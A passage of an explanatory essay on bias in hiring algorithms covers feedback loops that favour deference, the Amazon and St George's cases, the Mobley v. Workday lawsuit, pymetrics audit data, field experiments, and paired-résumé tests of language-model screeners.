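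Now let B be people who question instructions. If managers hired them only when they were exceptional, a model trained on a fair measure of integrity would favour them, and the worry about deference would be unfounded for that firm. But the usual label is a manager's rating, and managers who set a higher bar for outspoken applicants probably also underrate outspoken employees, which is the condition that undoes the result. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) uses performance reviews as its example of a skewed label, and points out that a fairness check based on such a label is skewed too.

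### When the people selected become the raters

So far the raters' habits have stayed the same, but a firm that promotes from within also changes who does the rating. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) models a hiring committee that rates candidates more highly when more of its members resemble them. Each group's real value stays fixed, but the committee never observes it. Hiring from a group raises that group's ratings next time and slightly lowers everyone else's. Standard learning algorithms, which favour whatever has scored best, often settle on the worse group. A nearly optimal strategy is to hire from each group in turn and drop one only when the evidence against it is clear.

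This loop can arise without anyone intending to discriminate. *Self-image Bias and Lost Talent* (Siniscalchi and Veronesi, 2026) models a profession in which academics accept newcomers whose research style matches their own, and those newcomers then become referees too. In the model, men and women are equally productive and differ only slightly in how common each style is. If referees judged quality alone, the profession would approach an even split between men and women regardless of its starting point. When referees favor their own style and the model is calibrated to data on economists, the share of women settles at about 20%. Those accepted also tend to have the styles that are common among men, so the profession loses good work of other kinds.

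The same can happen with deference, as a variation on the last section's invented example shows. Integrity (T) and deference (D) are again independent, but the firm now selects the top 10% on the score

S = 0.8T + bD

The first managers care a little about deference, so b starts at 0.2. The people selected become the next managers, and the more deferential they are, the more they value it in others. Each later b is 0.2 plus 0.3 times the mean deference of the last group selected. The top 10% again average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean on the score, which gives

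mean deference = 1.755b / √(0.64 + b²)

mean integrity = 1.755 × 0.8 / √(0.64 + b²)

| Group selected | b | Mean deference | Mean integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.54 |
| Long run | 0.46 | 0.88 | 1.52 |

Deference doubles and then levels off, while integrity falls by about a tenth. The firm would have trouble noticing this loss because its managers' ratings of the people it selects improve every time, rising on average from 1.45 to 1.62.

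The loop levels off because the mean deference of the top 10% can't exceed 1.755, however much the managers value deference, so b can never rise above 0.73. Each increase in b also adds less deference than the one before. Raising b by 0.1 adds at most 0.22 to mean deference, which raises the next managers' b by 0.3 times that, or at most 0.066. Any difference in starting b therefore shrinks by at least a third each round, and the firm ends up at a mean deference of 0.88 whether its first managers were meek or rebellious. Pagan and colleagues note that such saturation can stabilize a loop that would otherwise reinforce itself. Valdrighi and colleagues restate a similar condition from retraining theory: repeated retraining settles down if the population reacts weakly enough to each new model and the developer has everyone's outcomes.

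This can change if managers influence their successors more strongly. Suppose the first managers have no preference either way, and the multiplier is 0.6 instead of 0.3. Any slight tilt now grows, as it does whenever the multiplier is above about 0.46. If the first group selected happens to be slightly deferential, mean deference rises to 1.14, and if slightly defiant, it falls to −1.14. Two firms that began almost alike would end up choosing opposite kinds of people, and mean integrity in both would be 1.33 rather than the 1.755 they could have had.

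If each generation of managers inherits its predecessors' b and adds 0.3 times its own mean deference, b grows without limit, and mean integrity falls to 0.38 by the tenth group. Preferences could accumulate this way if new managers learn the job from the old ones' ratings and then add their own taste. *First-order transition in a model of prestige bias* (2019) similarly concludes that bias in repeated evaluations runs away when evaluators rely heavily on impressions from the previous round, even if they are rational and mean well.

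The outcome is also worse when the features measure deference more reliably than integrity. With the reliabilities from the last section (0.81 for deference and 0.25 for integrity) and the original multiplier of 0.3, the loop still levels off, but mean deference settles at 1.25 and mean integrity falls from 0.80 to 0.54.

The multiplier is the weakest part of the example, because it assumes that deferential managers reward deference. Some might prefer a colleague who will speak up for them. The assumption can be tested against studies of people at work and, more artificially, with simulated boards chosen by AI screeners.

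An employer can weaken the loop without knowing the multiplier by assigning some of the rating to people the score did not select. If outsiders of average deference provide half the ratings, mean deference settles at 0.60 instead of 0.88, and mean integrity at 1.65 instead of 1.52. The outsiders need to be independent of the screening model, because managers hired from another firm that uses the same model would have much the same preference.

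## Documented cases: Amazon, a London medical school and Workday

In theory, a screening model can learn a preference that nobody intended. To show that this happens in practice, people most often cite a recruiting tool that Amazon built and later abandoned.

### Amazon's résumé models

Almost everything public about Amazon's recruiting tool comes from one Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous people who knew the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, wrote programs to find candidates and score them from one to five stars. One source said Amazon wanted to put in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those.

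Amazon's team built 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location, and taught each one to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The company had received these résumés over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 it had realised that the models did not rate men and women alike for software and other technical jobs. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as programming languages, but favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

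Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral towards the terms it had found. According to Dastin's sources, this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Verbs such as "executed" can also be clues to an applicant's sex. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, after executives lost hope in the project.

Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. Nobody has published a figure for how many women the tool affected, if any.

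The biggest gap in the story is that Dastin did not name the label, the outcome the models were trained to predict. Dastin reported that they learned from patterns in past résumés, and attributed the bias to most of these coming from men. But a shortage of women isn't always enough to produce a penalty. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply, the firm hires 10% of each, and a model learns to predict who was hired. Women then make up a fifth of both the people hired and the people rejected. If the women with "women's" on their résumés were hired at the same rate as everyone else, the word doesn't help the prediction and gets no weight. With this label, a penalty would suggest that recruiters had rejected these women at a higher rate, or that the model had picked up a chance pattern.

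If the label was being a current engineer, the gender imbalance alone could have produced the bias. Rachel Goodman of the American Civil Liberties Union gave roughly this explanation in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, noting that presumably few of Amazon's engineers had attended the women's colleges. Suppose "women's" appears on 2% of the engineers' résumés and on 6% of those in a comparison group. If no other feature accounts for the difference, logistic regression gives the word a weight of about −1.14. An application that would score 0.60 without the word scores 0.32 with it, which is below a cut-off of 0.5, even if no recruiter ever penalized an applicant for the word.

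The same penalty could therefore come from recruiters' prejudice or from the make-up of the staff. A fairer comparison group might fix the second problem but would not fix the first.

Dastin's sources said that Amazon's models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and that Amazon shut the project down when results were coming out almost at random. This conflicts with the usual account, in which the machine faithfully learned the company's biased history, because a faithful copy of Amazon's past hiring would be unlikely to produce such results. The sources blamed problems with the data but gave no details. The number of terms may have contributed. Even if none of the 50,000 terms had any bearing on the outcome, a conventional 5% significance test would pass about 2,500 of them by chance. Splitting the work among 500 models would also have left fewer examples for each.

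A model can be nearly useless at finding good engineers and still favour men. If almost every applicant lists the same skills, those skills can't distinguish good applicants from bad ones, and the model is left with differences in wording, some of which depend on sex. This resembles the earlier example of a score that mostly tracked deference because deference was easier to detect than integrity. Amazon may therefore have dropped the tool mainly because it didn't work, and might have kept it longer if it had found good engineers, even with the bias.

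A less obvious bias in Amazon's models might have gone undetected. If the models had given higher scores to résumés containing "assisted" and "supported" because past managers liked compliant staff, people could have read the list of favoured words without noticing anything wrong.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

During the 1980s, St George's, a medical school in London, used a computer program to decide which applicants to interview. The program's author designed it to grade applicants as the school's own selectors did, so the label was clearly the selectors' judgment. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, put the program's agreement with the selectors at 90 to 95%.

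In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, which then enforced Britain's law against racial discrimination, found that the school had discriminated by race and sex. The program had given women and people with non-European names a lower chance of an interview. According to Lowry and Macpherson, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview for this reason.

The program did what it was built to do, which was to match the selectors. They had treated these applicants worse, so it did too. A program that treated those 60 applicants fairly, 3% of the 2,000, would have agreed with the selectors slightly less often and so looked slightly worse.

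The program made the bias easier to prove. After two of the school's lecturers took their concerns to the Commission, investigators could examine how the program treated names and sex. This supports Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that a model is easier to inspect than a recruiter, although in this case the inspection depended on employees being willing to report their own school.

### Mobley v. Workday

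Workday sells software that employers use to post jobs and handle applications. The lawsuit against it is the first to challenge AI screening software so broadly, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report published by Insurance Journal. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. According to *Plaintiff Derek Mobley's Notice of Motion and Motion for Conditional Certification* (2025), he had applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race.

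The plaintiffs now allege that Workday's tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the case continue on a theory of disparate impact. Under that theory, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if no one intended to discriminate.

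In May 2025 Lin granted preliminary certification of a "collective" for the age claim, allowing other applicants aged 40 or over to be notified of the case and choose to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) limits the group to people whom Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" without recommending them. Certification at this stage requires little more than plausible allegations, and Workday called the order a "preliminary, procedural ruling" in a statement quoted by KEYT, a Californian television station. Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period covered. Lin replied that this rough figure did not account for the limits on who could join, and that the number of people allegedly harmed was no reason not to notify them.

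On 22 June 2026, Lin widened the case by allowing people who lived and applied outside California to bring claims under the state's anti-discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Lin also let one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, argue that screening software can use proxies for illness. Insurance Journal gives employment gaps as an example, and *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, adds medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Lin dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination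 law.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Lin will hear the two motions on 9 March 2027.

### What Workday's tools do and what they learned from

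Workday says its technology looks only at job qualifications. According to the company, its Candidate Skills Match feature uses AI to extract skills from a job posting and an application, then reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. The November filings cover two more features, Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data. Workday also says that customers choose whether to switch the features on and that the customers' own recruiters decide whom to reject.

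The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which Workday disputes. An earlier version of the complaint, quoted in the District Court's order, alleged that the algorithms "are only trained on incumbent employees at a company". It tied this allegation to a feature called Workday Assessment Connector and to pymetrics, the maker of the screening games described earlier. It also alleged that the connector can detect an employer's dislike of a protected group and then recommend fewer members of that group. This would be a feedback loop, because the software would learn from the employer's rejections which applicants to leave out.

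Workday's lawyers told the court that the connector only links employers to other companies' AI, but offered no evidence. The allegation fits pymetrics, which used current employees as its positive examples. It may not fit the three features in the November filings, which do not include the connector.

If Workday's description of Candidate Skills Match is right, the feature could work without having learned from any employer's past hires. It could still disadvantage older people, for instance if they describe a skill in words that newer job postings no longer use. Age is also not hard to infer from an application. When Workday objected that nobody could tell which applicants were over 40, Lin suggested using graduation year or work experience as a proxy, and the same information is available to a program that processes the résumés.

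Workday also argued that any effect of the connector would depend on the make-up of each employer's existing workforce, so applicants to different employers should not sue together. In theory, a model that learned from current staff would indeed tend to favour younger applicants at a firm with young staff and might favour older ones elsewhere. Lin held that such differences did not rule out a collective at this early stage, because the plaintiffs could still try to show an overall effect with statistics.

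### The evidence so far

A rejection that arrives at 1:50 a.m. suggests that no person read the application. But a fixed rule that the employer set, such as requiring a particular licence, can reject people just as quickly. Lin compared software that does nothing more than apply such a rule with a spreadsheet, and excluded people rejected that way from the collective.

A hundred rejections are also hard to interpret. According to the plaintiffs, who cite a Workday witness, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, only about one person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. But the firm that Li and colleagues studied received some 200 applications per opening. If a firm like that made one hire per opening and every application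 had the same chance, 61% of people would fail 100 times in a row. Chances also vary from person to person, and people who struggle to find work send more applications. Mobley's record is a reason to investigate the software, but it can't show that the software was at fault.

Workday argues that the plaintiffs' own statements suggest its AI was not responsible, because they report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. If that is correct, the rejections alone don't implicate the features. However, the comparison doesn't measure what share of older and younger applicants advanced at each kind of employer, so a moderate bias could easily go undetected. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contained no ages, and that the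 expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously, but outsiders cannot check the results. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, an article by three lawyers, advises companies to put bias testing under the direction of legal counsel for this reason. Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, since the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Workday controlled it. She did order it to produce reports on the demographics of its own workforce, because Workday screens its own applicants with the same tools.

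### Why cases cannot give a rate

The St George's case alone proves that a screening program can carry its makers' past bias into new decisions. Such cases can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many other programs do the same or how many don't. More than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys cited by Insurance Journal, yet few applicants have sued. Experts told Reuters that many applicants may not know that software screened them.

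The public learns about a model mostly when an insider talks or an applicant sues, except in the few places whose hiring laws require audits. This resembles the selective labels problem, since the facts come out only for models that somebody investigated. Those models may be worse than average, because problems attract attention, or better, if the firms with the worst tools are the most careful to keep them private.

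People also look hardest for the kinds of bias that the law forbids. An applicant whom a model marks down for questioning instructions will probably never suspect it and would usually have no legal claim, although employers have used personality tests to keep out union supporters. The lack of a famous case is therefore weak evidence that models don't select for deference. To estimate how common any of these biases is, researchers need records from many employers, including ones nobody has complained about.

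## What data from deployed hiring systems show

Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues records of 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people made for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The employers work in 11 industries, including finance, manufacturing and warehousing, and most are in North America. Pymetrics could remove confidential company information from the paper but could not veto its findings.

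### How pymetrics trained a model

Each model learned by comparing the game results of at least 50 of the employer's current staff with random profiles from pymetrics' database. Nobody had judged the people in those profiles to be bad at the job, and some might have been excellent at it. The model therefore learned what set the employer's staff apart from other players, which may not be what makes someone good at the job.

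The games measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed, planning ability, trust and altruism. The trust measure covers how readily a player trusts others, not whether others can rely on the player. Whether a trait counts for or against an applicant depends on the training data. If the 50 employees are less trusting than the random profiles, the model will tend to give less trusting applicants higher scores. Similarly, if some pattern of play reveals deference, a company whose staff rarely object could get a model that gives higher scores to applicants who play like them.

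### Racial gaps that pooling hid

US regulators look for adverse impact, meaning that a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most selected group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest rate is 0.90 of the highest, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Pymetrics' researchers had earlier reported a similar result.

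But the US guidelines apply the standard to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues did too. They had enough data to test 772 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants, and 136 of them (17.6%) met both conditions. Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some gaps by chance, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5% of flagged positions. That left 82 positions, or 10.62%.

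Nearly a third of Black applicants (30.7%) applied to at least one of these positions, which received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more applications would have gone forward. The same test found adverse impact against Asian applicants at 47 positions, against women at 17 and against men at one.

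Pooling can hide such gaps because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. In the researchers' example, a vendor that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still have equal rates overall. Gaps in the same direction can disappear too, if groups apply to different jobs. Suppose one position recommends 80% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants, and a more selective position recommends 40% and 30%. Both have a ratio of 0.75 and fail. If White applicants divide evenly between the two and three quarters of Black applicants choose the easier one, the pooled rates are 60% and 52.5%. That ratio is 0.875, so the vendor passes. (New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to tell auditors to pool data from several employers.)

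The gaps are surprising because pymetrics tried to prevent them. According to Raghavan and colleagues, the company tested each model for adverse impact before using it on real applicants. If it found any, it removed or gave less weight to features correlated with the affected group. Pymetrics also paid outside researchers to inspect seven models, and they confirmed that training included a constraint against adverse impact.

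Bommasani and colleagues couldn't see how pymetrics had developed the models and don't establish what went wrong. One plausible explanation is that the people in the vendor's test data differed from those who later applied. A way of playing the vendor's games that is unrelated to race in a worldwide database may be related to it among applicants for one warehouse job. Pymetrics may also have adjusted some models only until they just met the four-fifths threshold. If so, a slightly different set of applicants would push some of them below it.

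The extent of adverse impact is uncertain because 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups studied, and the researchers expect that they undercounted it. It also doesn't prove that a model misjudged anyone, because the data contain no independent measure of how good the applicants were.

Pymetrics knew which groups to check and had data on race, a legal threshold to aim for and a method of repair, but it still missed gaps at dozens of positions. A vendor worried about deference would start with none of these advantages.

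### People rejected by every model

When many employers use the same or similar algorithms, which researchers call an algorithmic monoculture, a person rejected by one employer may be more likely to be rejected by others. Among the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, about 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, which is the average across positions, the figure would be about 3%. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected for all of them, compared with roughly 0.02% under the same assumption. However, that 4% is only about 21 people.

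Part of the reason is that pymetrics stored each applicant's results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a cold would be judged on those results for most of a year. Also, 42 models were each used for positions at more than one company. Anyone who applied to two positions that used the same model would get the same score for both, although few people did.

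For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom every company ignored was about what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra repeated rejections at pymetrics may come from having one vendor assess everyone. But Kline and colleagues deliberately made their invented applicants equally appealing, and real applicants differ in ability. Some people whom every pymetrics model rejected may have been poor candidates for all of those jobs. Bommasani and colleagues concede that they can't tell, because they have no measure of applicant quality.

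Because a model always gives the same score to the same gameplay, pymetrics could calculate how applicants would have fared if they had applied more widely. It ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and each applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. A sample of this size can't rule out that up to about 0.3% of applicants would be rejected by every model, which would be about 10,000 people in the full data.

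Nobody applies to 495 jobs, so the researchers also simulated people who applied only to positions that shared at least one applicant with their real choices. These people needed 25 applications to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently. A recommendation meant only that a recruiter might look at the application.

The simulation is some evidence that the models don't all share a single strong preference. If every model had required compliant play, for example, people who played otherwise would have failed almost everywhere. The models could still share a weaker preference, because that would produce the pattern the researchers found, with more repeated rejections than expected by chance but few people rejected by every model.

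### What vendors disclosed

In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues searched the websites of 18 vendors, including pymetrics, for what they said about their labels and whether their scores worked. Eight vendors built models from data on a client's past and current employees. The client generally chose what these models predicted, such as performance reviews, sales or length of stay. Nothing on the websites suggests that vendors checked what a client's performance reviews rewarded.

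The vendors' websites had little information about validity, the degree to which a score predicts or measures what the vendor claims. Most did not make clear whether the vendor had tested this. Pymetrics offered a small case study. Good&Co published fairly rigorous studies of its personality questionnaire, but nothing similar for the algorithm that used the answers to recommend people for "culture fit". By contrast, 15 of the 18 vendors mentioned bias, and seven discussed adverse impact or legal compliance. The researchers read only public material, so vendors may have done more in private, and practices may have changed since 2019.

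US law helps explain why vendors wrote more about bias than about validity. The federal guidelines require employers to validate a selection method only if it has an adverse impact. A vendor that removes the adverse impact therefore removes the legal need to show that the score measures anything useful. Clients may still have business reasons to ask for proof.

A score that selected deferential people at equal rates from every racial group and both sexes would not trigger this requirement. A validation study might not expose the preference for deference either, because the guidelines accept a correlation with job outcomes as evidence of validity. If the outcome is a rating from supervisors who like agreement, a deference score will correlate with it.

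### Giving unfamiliar applicants a chance

Models trained only on people a firm has already selected can keep missing others who would do well. Li and colleagues tested a remedy on 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at one Fortune 500 company. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of the applicants but under 5% of the hires.

The economists fitted a standard model to data on the 2,617 people whom the company interviewed in 2016 and 2017. The model used education, work history, demographics and similar information to predict whether the company would hire someone it interviewed. They then had the model choose among the 39,947 applications that arrived from January 2018 to April 2019, taking as many people each month as the recruiters had. After every 100 applicants, they updated the model with the outcomes of its choices, where outcomes existed.

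A competing model made the same kind of prediction but added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose features are unusual in the training data. Suppose the only feature is whether someone studied theatre. If 10 of 1,000 past interviewees did, the uncertainty for a theatre graduate is 0.31. If 100 did, it is 0.09. The model therefore selects applicants with unusual features early on, and the bonus shrinks as their interview results come in. If theatre graduates keep failing interviews, the model stops selecting them.

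The models were hard to evaluate because of selective labels. The company had interviewed only about 5% of applicants, so most of the applicants the models selected had no recorded outcome. The economists began with applicants the company had interviewed. Where the standard model's ratings disagreed with the recruiters' apparent preferences, the company hired 17–20% of the applicants the model rated higher and 5–8% of those the recruiters seemed to prefer.

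That comparison leaves out everyone the recruiters rejected, perhaps for good reason. To include them, the economists gave more weight to interviewees who had been unlikely to get an interview. If applicants of a certain kind had a 5% chance of an interview, each one interviewed stood for 20 applicants. This works only if recruiters did not pick the best of those 20 using information missing from the data. That is plausible here because recruiters never met the applicants and saw mostly the same standardised information that the data contained, though they did see a few extra details, such as the name of a university where the data recorded only its rank.

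The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, which let the economists check this assumption. Some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot hidden quality, the applicants whom strict recruiters let through should have done better at interview than those whom lenient ones did, but they did no better. Among borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned to a lenient recruiter, those with high scores from either model were more likely to get the job.

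The table shows who would have reached the interview stage under each method. The hiring rates for the two models are estimates from the weighting method.

| Who chooses | Hired after interview | Black or Hispanic | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Standard model | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Model with uncertainty bonus | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

Both models chose people whom the company was much more likely to hire. The standard model cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half, while the model with the bonus more than doubled it. The hiring rate was about five percentage points lower with the bonus, although the economists' noisy monthly estimates suggest that the gap had closed by the end.

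Hiding race, ethnicity and gender from the model with the bonus reduced the Black and Hispanic share to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and slightly lowered the hiring rate. Using a quota to make the standard model's choices match the make-up of the applicant pool worked much worse, and only about 10% of those chosen would have been hired. The economists think this is because applications arrive continuously, so a quota forces the model to take a fixed number from each group in every batch, however strong that batch is.

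The economists also simulated a year in which Black applicants steadily became more likely to succeed at interview. The model with the bonus detected the change much sooner than the standard model because it was already selecting some of these applicants. The standard model rarely selected any, so it had little data on how they performed.

Rambachan and Roth's "bias reversal", in which a model favours the group that managers discriminated against, depends on managers knowing something relevant that isn't in an applicant's file. Recruiters at this company apparently had no such knowledge, and the standard model chose fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than they did.

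The main weakness is still the label, "hired", which the company decides. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had performance ratings, too few to train a model. An uncertainty bonus makes up for missing data about a group, but it can't correct a consistent prejudice among the people who judge the outcome. If interviewers prefer candidates who agree with them, the model will select some outspoken applicants, the interviewers will reject them, and the model will learn to screen out similar applicants, probably faster than the standard model would.

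### Field comparisons with human recruiters

Li and colleagues worked from old records, but Cowgill changed real decisions. At the company hiring software engineers, the model overrode human screeners at random, so some candidates the screeners would have rejected got interviews. The interviewers did not know whether the model or a screener had chosen a candidate. The candidates whom only the model had picked passed their interviews more often, were 18% more likely to accept an offer, and, once hired, were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive.

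The gains came from candidates whom recruiters tended to overlook, such as people from less prestigious colleges, without a referral or with no work experience. The model found these candidates even though it had learned from the same company's past choices, which Cowgill attributes to the screeners' inconsistency. Depending on the day or on who reviewed the file, screeners sometimes let through someone with an unusual background. Some of these people did well, and the model learned from them. If the screeners had rejected such candidates every time, the model would have had no such examples to learn from and would have copied the prejudice.

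Cowgill also proves that if outcomes are graded unfairly enough, no amount of inconsistency in selection will help, and the model can only entrench the bias. For example, hiring a few outspoken people by luck would not correct a bias toward deference if their supervisors then marked them down.

A newer experiment comes closer to measuring trustworthiness. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and received 3,296 applications. Four professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool separately scored the same 1,019 interviews. The tool read only transcripts. Its developer had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews that experts rated for qualities such as communication, composure and "dependability".

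The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the tool's scores than on the recruiters' shortlists, and the share of people from underrepresented racial minorities was over 7 points higher. The tool's scores were also generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting how applicants were doing a year later, according to their LinkedIn profiles. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a recruiter's opinion of an applicant's first answer affected the scores for the other answers.

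To assess dependability, the interview asked applicants about a time they did the right thing when an easier option was available. A cook who had refused to serve spoiled chicken would have a good answer, but so would anyone who could make up a similar story, because the tool learned which answers experts rate highly and could not check what applicants had done. The LinkedIn outcomes don't show whether applicants were dependable, since they covered only whether people had changed jobs, found work or reached a senior position. These outcomes depend on other employers' preferences and on how hard people look for work. In the field experiments of *Better Together* (2025), applicants who completed an AI interview were more likely to report a new job than those who didn't, even if they had failed the interview. The paper interprets this as a sign of motivation rather than ability.

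The format of an interview can also filter out applicants before any model scores them. In an experiment by Avery and colleagues, only 40% of applicants asked to record answers alone did so, while 85% of a comparison group confirmed that they were still interested. Many strong applicants dropped out when asked to record, and women did so more often than men. With a live online interview, 68% stayed. There is little evidence that the people who stayed were those most comfortable with AI. Telling applicants that AI would judge their recordings lowered completion by only 3 points, which could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment by Avery and co-authors, using AI narrowed the gap between men and women in completing applications.

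### No measure of deference

These studies could compare races and sexes because many applicants had reported their race and sex. None of the studies measured whether the people selected were more deferential than those turned down. Some of the traits they measured may overlap with deference, but the results don't clearly suggest that the people selected were either more or less deferential. Cowgill found that the candidates whom the model added did better on leadership and cultural fit, as judged by their future colleagues. An interviewer might see someone who agrees a lot as a good cultural fit, but is less likely to see them as a leader.

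There is no reason to assume that a model favours conformists more than a recruiter does. In Cowgill's experiment, the model selected more people with unusual backgrounds than the screeners did. However, people with unusual backgrounds are not necessarily more willing to object, so a model could easily select people from varied backgrounds who are much alike in their willingness to object.

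## Experiments with language models as screeners

Researchers can test whether a detail changes how a model treats an applicant by submitting two applications that differ only in that detail and comparing the responses. Hiring records don't allow this comparison. Economists developed this paired-résumé method to study human employers. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, and those with distinctively White names drew 50% more replies than those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters later found a smaller gap, 1.6 percentage points, across 108 US companies.

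The method suits language models because a researcher can run thousands of pairs without wasting employers' time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 large language models (LLMs) 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. For each candidate, the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

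GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, answered yes to White names 2.12 percentage points more often than to Black names. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and nine of them favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

Gao and colleagues think developers' efforts to remove bias after the initial training may explain the reversal, but their experiment can't confirm this, and it included only one model from 2023. The result conflicts with the experiment described by VoxDev, in which leading models gave Black men lower scores. The direction of a bias evidently depends on the model and the test, so an audit of one model is a poor predictor of bias in its successor.

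A small average gap can also hide many cases where an applicant would have got an interview under another name. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, but most of these differences cancelled out and left a gap of 3 points.

### What a forced choice measures

Many experiments give a model two résumés and ask which is better. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, found that the answer can depend heavily on whether the model is allowed to call a tie.

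In one experiment, researchers wrote 20 anonymous résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, which differed only in a passage about activities and interests. In most versions, this passage hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. All the résumés listed English as the only language. Nine models identified the intended background 76% of the time overall. They were always right when the hints were explicit, and between 9% and 69% of the time when the hints were faint. Deleting names therefore leaves plenty of proxies in the text, as the theory of redundant encodings predicts.

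When Chen and Xiao made the models choose between two résumés, the models selected minority candidates 0.39 times as often as Anglo ones, far below the four-fifths threshold. They also tended to pick whichever résumé came first. But when ties were allowed, seven of the nine models called a tie in at least 94% of pairs. When the models scored résumés one at a time, any ethnic gap common to the models was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100.

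A forced choice shows which résumé a model ranks higher but not by how much. A model that would score two candidates 80.1 and 80.0 makes the same choice as one that would score them 90 and 60. Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, and it does exaggerate how differently the models rate the candidates. But an employer with one interview slot left also has to choose, and a tiny difference in rating could decide who gets it.

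### Can the models find the better candidate?

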